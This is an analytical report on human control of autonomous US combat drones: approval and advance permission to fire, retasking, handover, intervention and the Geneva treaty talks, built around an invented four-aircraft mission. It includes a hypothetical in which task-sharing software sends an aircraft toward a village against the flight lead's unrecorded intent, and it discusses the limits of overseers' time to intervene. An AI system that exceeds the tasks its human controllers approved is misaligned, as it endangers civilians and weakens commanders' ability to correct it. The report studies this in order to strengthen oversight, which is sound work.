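A CCA that needs approval for each shot is therefore semi-autonomous, and one that fires unless somebody vetoes the shot is autonomous. Advance permission is harder to classify. A planner who permits attacks on "launchers in the search area" could claim to have selected a specific group of targets, which would make the aircraft semi-autonomous. But the aircraft decides which vehicles are launchers, and across a search area of 2,400 square kilometres that decision is most of target selection.

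The label determines who has to approve the weapon. Senior Pentagon officials must normally review an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before the forces receive it. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt. So are some supervised autonomous weapons, such as those that protect bases and crewed ships from sudden attacks and, since 2023, those that defend unmanned vehicles against objects rather than people. An air force that wanted to avoid the review would have a reason to describe "launchers in the search area" as a group that a human had selected.

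The directive only sets out when a weapon needs the extra review, according to Lawfare, although many people, including some in the Pentagon, think it bans certain weapons. The deputy secretary can waive most of the review "in cases of urgent military need", Breaking Defense reported. In 2019 a spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet needed the review. Either nobody had proposed a weapon autonomous enough to require one, or officials had waived it. Outsiders should at least be able to learn more about waivers in future, because the 2026 defence act includes a section on notifying Congress of them, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1061*.

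### Whether the directive has changed

On 5 June 2026, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump gave the defense secretary 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. The Pentagon does not appear to have published an update by early December, so the January 2023 version appears to be the latest public one. The Pentagon may have issued an update privately, and the memorandum provides for a classified annex of its own.

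The memorandum requires the updated directive to ensure that AI systems respect the chain of command, which it defines as a succession of "individuals" who exercise authority. Software isn't an individual in the ordinary sense, so it would be odd for the new directive to let software hold the right to release weapons. But an officer in the chain of command is an individual, and nothing in the memorandum prevents that officer from granting permission in advance.

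People also disagree about what the directive should cover. CSIS argued in July 2026 that officials apply the definition of an autonomous weapon to the drone or missile, although the software that picks the target may be running at a headquarters. It wants the definition to cover any "agent" that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, including software that commands other machines. Suppose a program in the operations centre picks the target and the launcher, then orders aircraft 2 to fire. An official who examined only the aircraft would see that it had followed an order, and could miss that no human had chosen the target.

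CSIS has identified a real gap, but its paper is inconsistent about what the proposed review would cover. The formal definition excludes Maven, the Pentagon's targeting software, as long as a person must approve each strike. Elsewhere, the paper extends the review to any agent whose actions "can lead to a kill or to destruction". That would include Maven and perhaps a program that schedules tanker aircraft. A review that broad would probably become a formality.

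The existing definition already depends on what a system does rather than what it is made of, as CSIS accepts. It might be enough to add a sentence saying that the definition applies to the aircraft and the software commanding it together. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, also favours an update over a rewrite, although he thinks nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. Human Rights Watch (2023) welcomed some new design and review requirements in the 2023 version but thought several changes to its definitions and terms had made it worse.

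### The Senate's rules

Some senators would rather put limits into law than wait for the Pentagon. Five of them introduced bills on military AI in May and June 2026, according to Just Security. On 10 June the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the annual defence bill, which includes rules on autonomous weapons. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) traces most of the text to Democratic senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and notes that the committee's Republican majority accepted it.

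The draft keeps the directive's phrase about appropriate human judgment and adds that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". Senator Mark Kelly had pressed for such a provision so that humans would keep authority over lethal force, as O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) report in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*. The new phrase is hardly clearer than the old one, but the requirements that come with it are more specific. A weapon covered by the rules would need:

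- human supervision, with enough monitoring data to make it possible
- a way to intervene or end an attack, and a fail-safe that allows manual control
- records of the data and logic behind its choice of targets
- tests under realistic conditions against an enemy that adapts.

The draft would also write the directive's review process into law, create a repository of reports on failures and near misses, and forbid using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It would not forbid advance permission to fire. Unless the final law or a new directive rules it out, an aircraft could meet the supervision requirement while its link works and then fire under that permission after the link fails.

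The testing rules may be hard to carry out because the draft gives much of the work to the Pentagon's independent testing office, and the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funds by two thirds. Congress could restore the money.

On 5 June, the House Armed Services Committee approved its own version, which tells the Pentagon to update the directive with many of the same issues in mind but lets it decide more of the details. The defence bill was still pending on 22 October, when Allison McManus, in the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, urged lawmakers to add strong limits. A committee's approval doesn't bind the Air Force, so the Senate rules won't determine who may release a CCA's weapons unless they become law.

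### The talks in Geneva

Other governments have tried to settle the matter by treaty through the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN agreement that already restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. Dozens of states have shown interest in a treaty banning autonomous weapons that lack "meaningful human control" or target people, and regulating the rest. Approving each shot would probably count as meaningful control if the human had time to look at the target. Whether advance permission counted would depend on how the treaty defined the phrase, which is about as vague as "appropriate levels of human judgment".

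The convention's review conference met in Geneva from 16 November 2026 to discuss a possible basis for a new agreement (Travers, *Regulating ‘Killer Robots’*, 2026). More than 100 states wanted new law. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led a push to negotiate a binding treaty within a year, according to the Guardian's reporting as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026). A clear majority supported a less ambitious proposal to negotiate one by 2028.

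Russia and the United States preferred to avoid new binding rules. China took a third position in a 2022 paper for earlier talks, proposing a ban on weapons that, among other conditions, work without any human involvement and cannot be stopped once they have started. The ban would not cover a drone with a veto button, even if the human had very little time to press it.

Each of the convention's 128 parties can block a decision, so a majority was not enough. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text shrank. By Thursday evening, delegates had put all the main parts of the proposal in brackets, which mark disputed wording. On Friday somebody suggested a "framework protocol", but few delegates seemed to know what that was. At about two o'clock on Saturday morning, the draft included a call for states to "negotiate" an instrument that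 included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and by half past three both had been removed.

The final text calls for states to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", which may have no legal force. Løvold, who plainly favours a treaty, concludes that states which want one must look outside the convention. States negotiated the treaties banning anti-personnel mines (1997) and cluster munitions (2008) that way, but neither Russia nor the United States joined. A treaty on autonomous weapons made this way might well shape what European air forces allow, but it would not bind the countries whose aircraft most concern its supporters. The existing law of war, including its duty to take precautions, still applies to all of those countries.

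### The argument from speed

The main military argument for advance permission is that asking a human takes time. It has four premises and a conclusion, some stronger than others.

1. *Seconds decide some fights.* This is true, but it depends on the fight. If two aircraft approach each other at a combined 600 metres a second, a five-second delay brings them 3 kilometres closer. At a distance of 60 kilometres this is a minor loss. At 6 kilometres it is half the remaining distance. A launcher that drives away at 40 kilometres an hour gains only about 55 metres in the same five seconds, so the premise does little for the invented mission, unless the launcher is about to fire.

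2. *A human can't answer fast enough.* CSIS argues that human operators won't be able to keep up with the volume of data and the pace of decisions. If all four aircraft ask the flight lead at once and each answer takes five seconds, the last aircraft waits for 20. But an air force can shorten the queue without removing the human. It can give the decisions to someone who isn't flying a fighter, as the Australians did. Or the flight lead can sort the targets while the aircraft are still getting into position, as in "live, live, die", so that an approval is ready when the aircraft needs it.

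3. *Enemies will let their software fire without asking.* Frank Kendall, a former US Air Force secretary, has acknowledged that this would put pressure on the West to do the same. The premise is plausible, but the evidence about present practice is mixed. CSIS writes that Russia already fields fully autonomous systems in Ukraine, and also that nobody has fielded "true end-to-end edge autonomy", meaning a drone that can do the whole job by itself. An enemy that fires without checking will also waste missiles on decoys and may hit its own aircraft, so it doesn't gain as much as the difference in speed suggests.

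4. *The software will make acceptably few mistakes.* This is the weakest premise, because air forces have published no error rates for CCAs that choose and attack targets by themselves. Supporters can reply that humans in a hurry make terrible mistakes too. In 1988 the crew of an American cruiser, the *Vincennes*, took an Iranian airliner for an attacking fighter and killed all 290 people aboard. That is a good reason to test software against human crews on the same problems, including crowded airspace. It isn't a reason to assume that the software would win.

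5. *Commanders should therefore give permission in advance.* At most, this follows for the situations in which all four premises hold. They are most likely to hold against missiles coming at the formation, where the time is short and nobody is aboard the target. They might hold for a short period in airspace that civilian aircraft have left, if trials support it and the commander limits the number of shots. They don't hold for a launcher beside a village, where an extra ten seconds costs little and the picture may contain people whom the software has missed.

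A veto is least useful as a compromise between speed and control when decisions must be made fastest. If five seconds is too short for a flight lead to approve a shot, it is also too short to find a good reason to reject one. In those cases, an air force should admit that it is giving advance permission and name the commander who gave it.

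## The right to retask aircraft in flight

Retasking means giving an aircraft a different task after its mission has begun. It determines which aircraft will be near which target a few minutes later, and therefore which shots anyone will have the chance to approve. It can still look like routine administration because it doesn't involve firing a weapon. In the invented mission, the flight lead may reassign the four aircraft within the hunt for launchers, and the duty officer in the air operations centre may take up to two of them for another mission.

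### Five grades of retasking

A retasking order can give an aircraft a new route, role, area, target or controller. Some of these changes cancel more earlier approvals than others. A validation applies to a target, so it usually remains valid when something about the aircraft changes. Permission to fire covers one weapon on one aircraft against one target, so it remains valid after far fewer changes.

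| What is new | Example | Fresh target validation? | Fresh permission to fire? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route | Aircraft 1 flies round a storm to reach the same place | No | Only if the direction of attack mattered |
| Role | Aircraft 3 stops searching and takes over a shot from aircraft 2 | No | Yes, because a different aircraft will shoot |
| Area | Aircraft 4 moves to a valley outside the search area | Yes, if the officer validated a class of targets only inside the old area | Yes |
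| Target | Aircraft 2 leaves the launcher to follow a command vehicle | Yes | Yes |
| Controller | The ground operator takes over aircraft 1 from the flight lead | No, unless the validation has expired | Yes, because the flight lead's permission lapses |

Even a new route can change who is at risk. A missile that approaches the launcher from the east might cross empty fields, while one from the west would cross the village. A flight lead's approval of the eastern route therefore doesn't cover the western one.

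Rerouting an autonomous aircraft also affects crews who have no part in the hunt for its target. Cantwell (2026) reports in *An Inside Look at the Air Force's Robot Wingmen* that US Air Force officers want every crew in a large formation to be able to trust an autonomous aircraft to stay in its assigned block of airspace. A controller who sends the aircraft out of its block needs clearance from whoever manages the airspace, even if the target hasn't changed.

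The duty officer's request at minute 35 combines nearly every grade. Two aircraft would leave the search area and switch from hunting launchers to protecting a tanker from enemy fighters, perhaps under a new controller. The targeting officer validated only mobile launchers, so the aircraft would arrive with no valid target and no permission to fire. Until somebody there provided both, they could only watch, jam radars or act as decoys. Their missiles might also be useless against fighters, because ground crews loaded the aircraft to attack lorries.

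One tap on a screen could cause all of this, so it would help if the controller saw a list of the approvals an order will cancel before confirming it.

### Cockpit or headquarters

In its study of who should direct CCAs, CSIS describes a trade-off between tactical responsiveness, or how quickly aircraft adapt to events around them, and operational effectiveness, or how well all the aircraft together serve the campaign. Letting a flight lead retask the aircraft favours responsiveness, because the flight lead knows most about the fight nearby, while leaving that decision to a headquarters favours effectiveness, because the headquarters knows most about the rest of the campaign.

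CSIS examines the trade-off in a fictional regional war. Thirty days into the war, the United States and its allies face an equally strong enemy across a front line and consider three air campaigns.

In a counterair campaign, which aims to win control of the air, CSIS would mostly let pilots direct the CCAs because air combat changes quickly. In its example, two F-35s, each with four CCAs, are hunting enemy fighters when the flight lead learns that there are more enemy aircraft than expected. She orders the CCAs to jam and harass them while the F-35s pull back. Defence against incoming aircraft and missiles is an exception. It also involves ships, ground batteries and radars over a large area, so CSIS would put an air defence commander in charge, on the ground or aboard a radar aircraft.

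An interdiction campaign attacks supplies and transport routes before they can help the enemy at the front. Here CSIS prefers the command centre, which can combine CCAs with weapons from other services. For example, the centre could send CCAs to escort a salvo of Tomahawk missiles that a destroyer and a ground battery fired together. The exception is strike coordination and reconnaissance, in which aircraft search a defined area for targets that may move. CSIS would leave those missions to the flight lead.

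Close air support means attacking enemy forces near friendly troops. CSIS again favours responsiveness, but the person best placed to direct the aircraft may be a soldier on the ground. Joint terminal attack controllers already guide pilots' attacks from among the troops. CSIS suggests they could take control of CCAs themselves, for instance to stop an enemy force from breaking out of a beach landing and seizing an airport.

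CSIS reasons from fictional scenarios and reports no trial, so its allocation is a set of hypotheses. It also assumes that both sides can still support their forces from space and through computer networks. This assumption probably favours the command centre, because a distant controller depends more on long-range links than a pilot a few miles away does. CSIS calls for war games and exercises to test cockpit controls under stress.

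The invented mission is a search for moving targets in a defined area, so CSIS would give it to the flight lead. But another of its examples closely resembles minute 35. A group of F-35s and CCAs is on a fighter sweep, which CSIS would normally run from the cockpit. When enemy fighters threaten a valuable aircraft hundreds of miles away, the command centre takes the CCAs to protect it, and the F-35s continue the sweep at greater risk.

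The type of mission is a good guide to who should direct aircraft within a mission, but it can't settle every dispute, because a headquarters still has to decide which mission the aircraft belong to. The invented mission divides the rights in the same way, but it still needs a rule for when the two holders disagree.

### Retasking from a fighter

In early October 2026, an F-22 pilot issued what the Air Force called "high-level tactical directives to a single YFQ-44A" (quoted in D'Urso, 2026, *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time*). The aircraft's software interpreted these orders and carried them out in real time, performing manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks (Stassis, 2026, *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight*). CCAs had flown beside crewed fighters that summer, but the fighters' pilots had not controlled them.

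Tests with a stand-in aircraft give a better idea of what such orders contain. The MQ-20 Avenger is an older General Atomics jet that the company uses to test autonomy software. An F-22 pilot directed one from a tablet over Nevada on 21 October 2025, according to Defense One's *The pilot of an F-22 just controlled a drone wingman in flight* (2025). In a later test from Edwards Air Force Base, the F-22's orders covered waypoints, a combat air patrol and a simulated attack on an airborne threat, according to Army Recognition's *U.S. Air Force pairs F-22 fighter with MQ-20 combat drone*. In a war, an order to change route would need very different approval from an order to attack a new target.

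The October flight is good evidence that a fighter pilot can retask a real CCA. It can't show how well a pilot would manage four:

- With one CCA, the pilot never has to choose which aircraft should take a new task, or work out who will cover the old one.
- A fighter and one CCA make a single pair of aircraft that must not collide. A fighter and four CCAs make ten pairs.
- If giving an order and checking the reply takes 20 seconds, retasking four aircraft one after another takes 80 seconds, during which the pilot also has to fly.

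The formation flight that Stassis reported in November suggests that software can handle much of the spacing, but it reveals less about the pilot's attention. Cantwell writes that pilots at first wanted as much information and detailed control as possible, then asked for less as they gained confidence, mostly in simulators. Having less information and control reduces their workload, as they will need with four aircraft, but it also makes it easier to miss that one of the four has changed its task.

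### Handing over control

The Air Force is developing a portable ground station that would let "the right operator, with the right permissions" control a CCA, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Tests Ground Stations for Commanding CCAs, Eyes Contract Next Summer*. Crews aboard radar aircraft such as the E-7 could also control CCAs. Five companies brought prototypes of the ground station to a trial in Ohio in 2026, where testers took measurements including weight and how long it took to connect and send a command. In April, Anduril used a kit of two cases and a rugged laptop to give its jet new tasks in flight.

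The controller can be far from the aircraft, and even on the ground. In a test announced in May 2026, a pilot in an F-35 on the ground sent commands beyond line of sight to an MQ-20 in the air, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-35 Controls General Atomics Drone in CCA Autonomy Test*. Because so many people can send orders, an air force must be able to tell who controls an aircraft at any moment.

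NATO has a standard, STANAG 4586, that lets one country's control station work with another's unmanned aircraft. Defense Update's *STANAG 4586* dates its ratification to 2002. It has five levels of interoperability:

1. The station receives the aircraft's data indirectly, through somebody else.
2. The station receives data directly from the aircraft.
3. The station also controls the payload, such as a camera.
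4. The station controls the aircraft itself, except for launch and recovery.
5. The station controls launch and recovery as well.

Levels 3 to 5 in NATO's draft third edition rest on the assumption that a unit other than the aircraft's own may operate it or its payload. They also allow two stations to share an aircraft, with one running the camera and the other flying. The two operators can then conflict if the one flying turns the aircraft away while the camera operator still wants to watch a launcher.

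The levels describe what a station can do. NATO states that complying with the standard doesn't determine how skilled the operators must be or how the forces should organise a shared operation. There is also no separate level for tasking an aircraft without flying it, which is most of what a CCA's controller does.

Engineers have improved the technical side of handover, but an air force still has to write the rule for when responsibility passes. The U.S. Army has expanded its messages based on the NATO standard to support fuller handover and contact with several aircraft at once. Fraunhofer IOSB's *Interoperability of Armed Forces Unmanned Systems* describes the European project INTERACT, which proposed a single standard control station for many kinds of unmanned vehicle, with a controlled way to pass each one to another station.

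Pilots in two-seat aircraft face a simpler version of this problem. One says, "You have control", and keeps hold of the controls until the other replies, "I have control." Under this rule, called positive acceptance, responsibility moves only when the new controller explicitly takes it. If the flight lead tries to hand aircraft 1 to the ground operator and gets no answer, the flight lead is still responsible for it. Without the rule, the flight lead might stop watching aircraft 1 before the operator starts.

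When someone hands control of an aircraft to an operator by radio, the operator may accept but the reply may get lost, so both believe they control the aircraft. Two people in a cockpit don't have this problem. More confirmations don't remove it, since the last message can always go missing. A better safeguard is to store the current controller's name aboard the aircraft and have its software refuse tasks from anyone else. The two people may still disagree for a while about who has control, but the aircraft will accept tasks from only one of them.

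The new controller also has to know the state of the aircraft and its controls before taking over. In April 2006, the console of an American border patrol drone froze, and the pilot moved control to the console beside it. A lever on the second console was in the position that cut off the fuel. The engine stopped, and the aircraft crashed near Nogales, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board blamed the pilot's failure to follow the checklist for switching consoles.

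The equivalent for an autonomous aircraft might be a ground station with an old map that doesn't show the limit around the village. A handover should therefore include the aircraft's current task, fuel, weapons and hard limits, and the targets the targeting officer has validated or rejected. The new controller should check these before accepting control.

### A change of software

In February 2026, the YFQ-44A changed software in mid-air, which the Lieber Institute describes as a switch between Hivemind and Anduril's own Lattice. The change raises the question of whether the aircraft was handed over to a new decision-maker.

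Formally, it didn't. The same people held the same rights before and after the switch, and neither program had any right to lose.

When an aircraft switches software in flight, its orders stay the same, but the new software may interpret them differently. Suppose the targeting officer rejected a vehicle at minute 30 because it was a timber lorry. If the new software doesn't receive the record of that rejection, it may report the lorry as a launcher. The flight lead could mistake this for fresh evidence from a second source.

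An air force should therefore treat a change of software as a handover, even though it transfers no rights. The new software should receive the whole state of the mission, and a person should check that it has. Any advance permission to fire should lapse, because the commander who gave it relied on test results for the old software.

The table for the invented mission has no row for the right to order such a switch. The ground operator could reasonably hold that right, provided the flight lead agrees and no attack is under way. The vendor shouldn't hold it.

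### Two orders for the same aircraft

Contradictory orders can kill people even when each order is reasonable on its own. In 2002, a Russian airliner was flying over Überlingen, in southern Germany, when an air traffic controller told its crew to descend while its collision-avoidance system instructed them to climb. The crew followed the controller and collided with a cargo aircraft that was descending because its own system had instructed it to. All 71 people aboard the two aircraft died. International rules now make clear that the collision-avoidance system takes priority over the controller.

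At minute 35 of the invented mission, aircraft 2 is watching the launcher near the village, and aircraft 1 is circling to see its other side. The launcher is starting to drive away from the houses. The flight lead wants to keep both aircraft for three more minutes so that aircraft 2 can fire once the launcher is clear. The duty officer wants them for the tanker because only they also carry air-to-air missiles.

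The tanker is 150 kilometres away, which is ten minutes' flight for the two aircraft at 15 kilometres a minute. Enemy fighters could reach the tanker at minute 49, so the two aircraft must leave by minute 39. The duty officer can calculate this, but the flight lead, who is following a launcher, probably can't.

Without a priority rule, the software might obey the latest order. The aircraft would then turn towards the tanker, back to the launcher and perhaps towards the tanker again, and do neither job. The table compares three better rules, both when the attack takes three minutes as planned and when it takes seven because the launcher stops beside a barn.

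| Priority rule | Attack takes 3 minutes | Attack takes 7 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Operations centre first | Aircraft reach the tanker at minute 45; launcher escapes | Aircraft reach the tanker at minute 45; launcher escapes |
| Flight lead first | Aircraft finish the attack and arrive at minute 48 | Aircraft finish the attack and arrive at minute 52, three minutes late |
| Operations centre first, with a deadline | Aircraft finish the attack and arrive at minute 48 | Aircraft break off at minute 39 and arrive at minute 49; launcher escapes |

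A rule that the operations centre's orders always take priority is easy to program, but in this case the aircraft would give up the launcher to reach the tanker four minutes early. Giving the flight lead's orders priority works if the attack goes to plan. If it doesn't, the flight lead decides how long the tanker must wait, despite knowing the least about the tanker.

The deadline rule seems best. The duty officer orders two aircraft to leave by minute 39, and the flight lead may release them at any time before that. If the flight lead doesn't respond, they leave at minute 39, unless one of them is guiding a missile already in flight. Under the mission's current rule, aircraft keep their tasks if the flight lead is silent, so a flight lead who is too busy to respond can veto the order by accident. The deadline rule would prevent this.

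The deadline rule works only if duty officers give the real deadline. An officer who worries about the tanker may write minute 36 to be safe, which would in practice restore the "operations centre first" rule. The order should therefore include the reason for the deadline, such as when the fighters could arrive. Where there is a choice of aircraft, the order should also state what the tanker needs rather than name particular aircraft. If aircraft 3 had carried the right missiles, the flight lead could have sent it and kept aircraft 2 over the launcher.

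### Software that proposes new tasks

Computers are good at working out things like which aircraft can reach a tanker by minute 49. The US Air Force has tested software for battle managers, the officers who direct aircraft and other forces during a fight, in a series of simulated battles in Las Vegas. It calls most of these experiments DASH, for Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming. In the first, in 2025, the software helped a staff make decisions seven times as fast, according to Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment*.

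The second DASH tested how well software could match weapons to targets. Henley reports in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* that the software gave recommendations in under ten seconds and was about as accurate as people. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or some 300 per problem. One tool's recommendations were valid only 70% of the time, though a single adjustment would have raised this above 90%. At 70%, a list of 300 options would contain about 90 invalid ones. No duty officer will read a list that long, so the software's ranking would largely determine which option the officer picks.

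In the third experiment, in September 2025, the tools planned whole courses of action, including routes, fuel and supporting aircraft. They took less than a minute, while people took about 19 minutes. *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026) reports that 97% of the best tool's plans were viable, compared with 48% of the people's plans. The gap is large, but it is between the best tool and typical human performance. The simulation also couldn't include weather properly, so people added events such as airfield closures by hand. One lieutenant described some of the outputs as "about 80% solutions" that gave the staff a good starting point.

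A larger trial in May 2026 linked three kinds of tool. Captain Adam Sochia, a battle manager, said that a tasking had taken his team 50 minutes to an hour a week earlier, and that with the software they could finish five or six in that time, or about one every ten minutes. Some of the improvement may have come from a week's practice, and the Air Force was still analysing the data when DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026) appeared. These taskings combined air, space and cyber forces, so they were harder than sending two aircraft to a tanker. Even so, ten minutes would be too long for the duty officer at minute 35, who has only four minutes to act.

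Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the experiments, distinguished between preparing a decision and making it. Henley quotes him in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* as saying that an air battle manager has no authority to order a space or cyber attack but should still prepare the options for a general who does. Similarly, retasking software can propose sending aircraft 1 and 2 to the tanker, work out the deadline and list the approvals that would lapse. The duty officer can then give the order.

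A later DASH experiment also changed the rules of engagement during the simulation, according to Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*. This is worth testing because a rule change can make a task unlawful without altering the aircraft's route, target or controller. Aircraft 2, for example, might still be watching the same launcher under an approval that is no longer valid. When the rules change, the software should suspend every affected approval and request new ones.

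### When aircraft share out the work

Some software lets aircraft divide a lost or departing aircraft's tasks among themselves without waiting for a person to decide. A flight test in July 2025 included a modest form of this independence. A real MQ-20 patrolled with several simulated aircraft until an operator gave one command to attack. The aircraft then manoeuvred, simulated missile launches, assessed the damage and returned to patrol without further input, according to Army Recognition's *U.S. Air Force F-35 fighter commands MQ-20 Avenger drone*. No person ordered the return to patrol at the time, but this retasking was harmless because it involved no new target.

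Sharing tasks among several aircraft is less predictable. Mathematicians call it the assignment problem: give each aircraft one task so that the total cost is as low as possible. Suppose the attack in the invented mission took too long, and aircraft 1 and 2 left for the tanker at minute 39. The launcher is still intact. One of the two remaining aircraft must watch it, and the other must search the north of the area. The software counts the kilometres each would have to fly to start each task:

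| | Watch the launcher | Search the north |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft 3 | 20 km | 15 km |
| Aircraft 4 | 35 km | 45 km |

Aircraft 3 is nearer the launcher, so the flight lead would expect it to go there. But aircraft 4 would then have to fly 45 kilometres north, and the two aircraft would fly 65 kilometres in total. If aircraft 4 watches the launcher and aircraft 3 goes north, the total is 50 kilometres. The software chooses this shorter plan, and aircraft 4 turns towards the village.

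Nobody approved aircraft 4 for that task. The flight lead had kept it over empty country because its missiles have a warhead large enough to damage the houses. The software has data on the distances, but nobody entered the flight lead's reason. Retasking the aircraft broke no rule, since it still can't fire without permission. But the aircraft with the smaller missiles has gone north, so if the launcher now stops and prepares to fire at the port, the flight lead will have to either use a missile that is too large or not fire.

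The planner could prevent this by marking "aircraft 4 watches the launcher" as forbidden. The software would then pick the 65-kilometre plan, which keeps the wrong weapon away from the village and adds only 15 kilometres of flying, or about a minute.

However, somebody has to think of the forbidden pairs beforehand, and the number of possible plans grows quickly. Two aircraft can divide two tasks, one each, in two ways, but ten aircraft can divide ten tasks in more than 3.6 million ways, too many for any flight lead to check. Approving types of swap is more practical. Aircraft could exchange search areas freely, but an aircraft could take on a task near civilians, or one that involves a possible target, only if the flight lead had approved that aircraft for it.

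The software should also announce each swap and its reason, for example "aircraft 4 is taking over the launcher from aircraft 2". Otherwise, at minute 40, the flight lead sees only that aircraft 4 has turned. The turn might be a sensible division of work, an order from the ground operator or a fault, and the flight lead has to decide whether to stop it without knowing which.

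## The right to intervene

The right to intervene is the authority to overrule what an autonomous aircraft is doing or about to do. A person intervenes when they think something may be going wrong, whereas retasking is meant to give the aircraft something more useful to do. At minute 40 of the invented mission, aircraft 1 and 2 have just left to protect the tanker, and aircraft 4 has turned towards the village. The flight lead doesn't know why and has to decide what to do.

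### Veto, abort, limit and takeover

A veto stops an action before it starts. If aircraft 2 proposes a shot and the flight lead says no, the aircraft keeps watching the launcher. An abort ends an action that has started. The aircraft then needs another task, because after breaking off its attack it may still be heading for the village at 900 kilometres an hour. A limit lets the aircraft continue under tighter rules, such as "watch the launcher, but from at least 10 kilometres away". In a takeover, a person chooses the aircraft's manoeuvres.

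A person who takes over a modern autonomous aircraft may have only limited control of it. According to Aerospace America, Anduril deliberately left out the stick and throttle that a ground pilot uses to fly an older drone. A person who takes over such an aircraft sets its heading, height and speed, and its flight controls carry out those commands. This helps if the mission software has made a bad choice, but not if the flight controls are at fault, as they were when a YFQ-42A crashed in April 2026.

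The invented mission's first set of rules reserved every kind of intervention for the flight lead, with the ground operator as successor. A better version would share some of them more widely:

| Form | Who may use it | What the aircraft does next | Who may undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veto | Flight lead or targeting officer | Keeps its task but doesn't take the step | Flight lead, on new evidence; the targeting officer too, if that officer vetoed |
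| Abort | Anyone taking part in the mission | Flies to a holding point that planners chose before take-off | Flight lead, after hearing the reason |
| Limit | Flight lead, ground operator or targeting officer | Carries on within the limit | Flight lead, with the agreement of whoever set it |
| Takeover | The one controller whose name is stored aboard | Follows direct orders | The same controller, by giving the task back to the software |

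### Who may stop an attack and who may restart it

In US Air Force training, any pilot in a practice fight may call "knock it off", and everyone must stop. Far fewer people may let an attack begin. In March 2001, a US Navy pilot killed six people when he bombed the wrong spot on a training range in Kuwait. According to DVIDS's *Pilot Error Caused Bombing Deaths at Kuwaiti Range*, he should have reported seeing both the target and the friendly troops, then waited for the words "cleared hot". He apparently never made the report, and released his bombs too early.

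There are good reasons for this imbalance. The first person to notice the bus beside the launcher could be the ground operator or an analyst who has no other say in the attack. Stopping an attack is also usually reversible, unlike a hit. A witness quoted by The Register (2004) said a technician from Raytheon, which makes the Patriot air-defence system, burst through a door shouting "Don't shoot!" A contractor has no place in the chain of command, but making the technician find an officer first would have been absurd.

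Restarting an attack takes more knowledge than stopping one, because somebody has to know why it stopped and whether that reason still applies. If the ground operator aborted because of the bus, the flight lead should hear that before resuming, and the targeting officer should confirm that the validation still holds.

A wrongful abort can be dangerous, though. The launcher may escape and fire at the port. In air combat, an aircraft that flies to its holding point may be an easy target. Wrongful aborts also become more likely as more people get the right to intervene. If each of five people has a 2% chance of wrongly stopping a sound attack, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one of them stops it is about 10%. With 20 people, it is about 33%.

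How sure someone should be before calling an abort depends on the two possible mistakes. Let p be the probability that something is wrong, H the harm from wrongly carrying on and C the harm from wrongly stopping. Stopping is better when

p × H > (1 − p) × C, or p > C / (C + H)

If hitting the village would be ten times as bad as losing the launcher, a person should abort when the chance of a mistake is above 9%. If the launcher is raising a missile to fire at a crowded port, the two harms may be equal, which would raise the threshold to 50%. Planners can do this calculation beforehand and tell people roughly how cautious to be, since nobody will do it during the flight.

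Planners can also reduce the harm from mistaken aborts. If an abort makes aircraft 2 hold fire for 30 seconds while it keeps the launcher in view, a mistaken one usually delays the strike by half a minute rather than losing the target. The person who called the abort can explain why during those 30 seconds. An air force should be slow to punish people for mistaken aborts made in good faith, since a ground operator who fears a reprimand will wait to be certain before calling one.

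### Whether there is enough time

Someone with the right to intervene, a working button and good judgement may still be too late. An intervention works only if

time to notice + time to understand + time to decide + link delay < time left before the act is irreversible

Suppose the flight lead takes 15 seconds to notice that aircraft 4 has turned, 20 to work out where it is going and 5 to decide what to do. The link delay, which here includes the aircraft's response time, adds 5 seconds, so the order takes effect 45 seconds after the turn.

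In one version of minute 40, the turn points aircraft 4 at a closed corner of the search area, where friendly artillery is firing. The corner is 20 kilometres away and the aircraft flies 15 kilometres a minute, so it will arrive in 80 seconds. The flight lead can stop it with 35 seconds to spare.

In another version, the turn puts aircraft 4 on a collision course with aircraft 3, which is 10 kilometres away and flying towards it at the same speed. They will meet in 20 seconds, 25 seconds before the flight lead can intervene, so calling the flight lead "on the loop" for collisions would be misleading.

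A better alarm would help people notice sooner. *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (2026), a study of people supervising autonomous ground and air vehicles, found that tactile alerts, with or without visual ones, improved awareness compared with visual alerts alone and didn't add to workload. But even if a vibrating wrist alert cut the time to notice from 15 seconds to 2, the total would be 32 seconds, which is still too long.

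The flight lead saves the most time by acting before understanding the situation. If the flight lead feels the buzz and immediately orders aircraft 4 onto a heading that planners have already checked, the total time falls to 12 seconds and the two aircraft miss each other. However, the flight lead will also stop many harmless turns. Letting the software avoid collisions by itself would be safer still.

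The time condition also shows a flaw in the mission's original rule, which let the ground operator intervene only after the flight lead had been silent for ten seconds. In the collision case, that is half the time available. A waiting period makes sense for takeovers, where two people could give conflicting orders, but not for aborts, where a second call does no harm.

### How many aircraft one person can supervise

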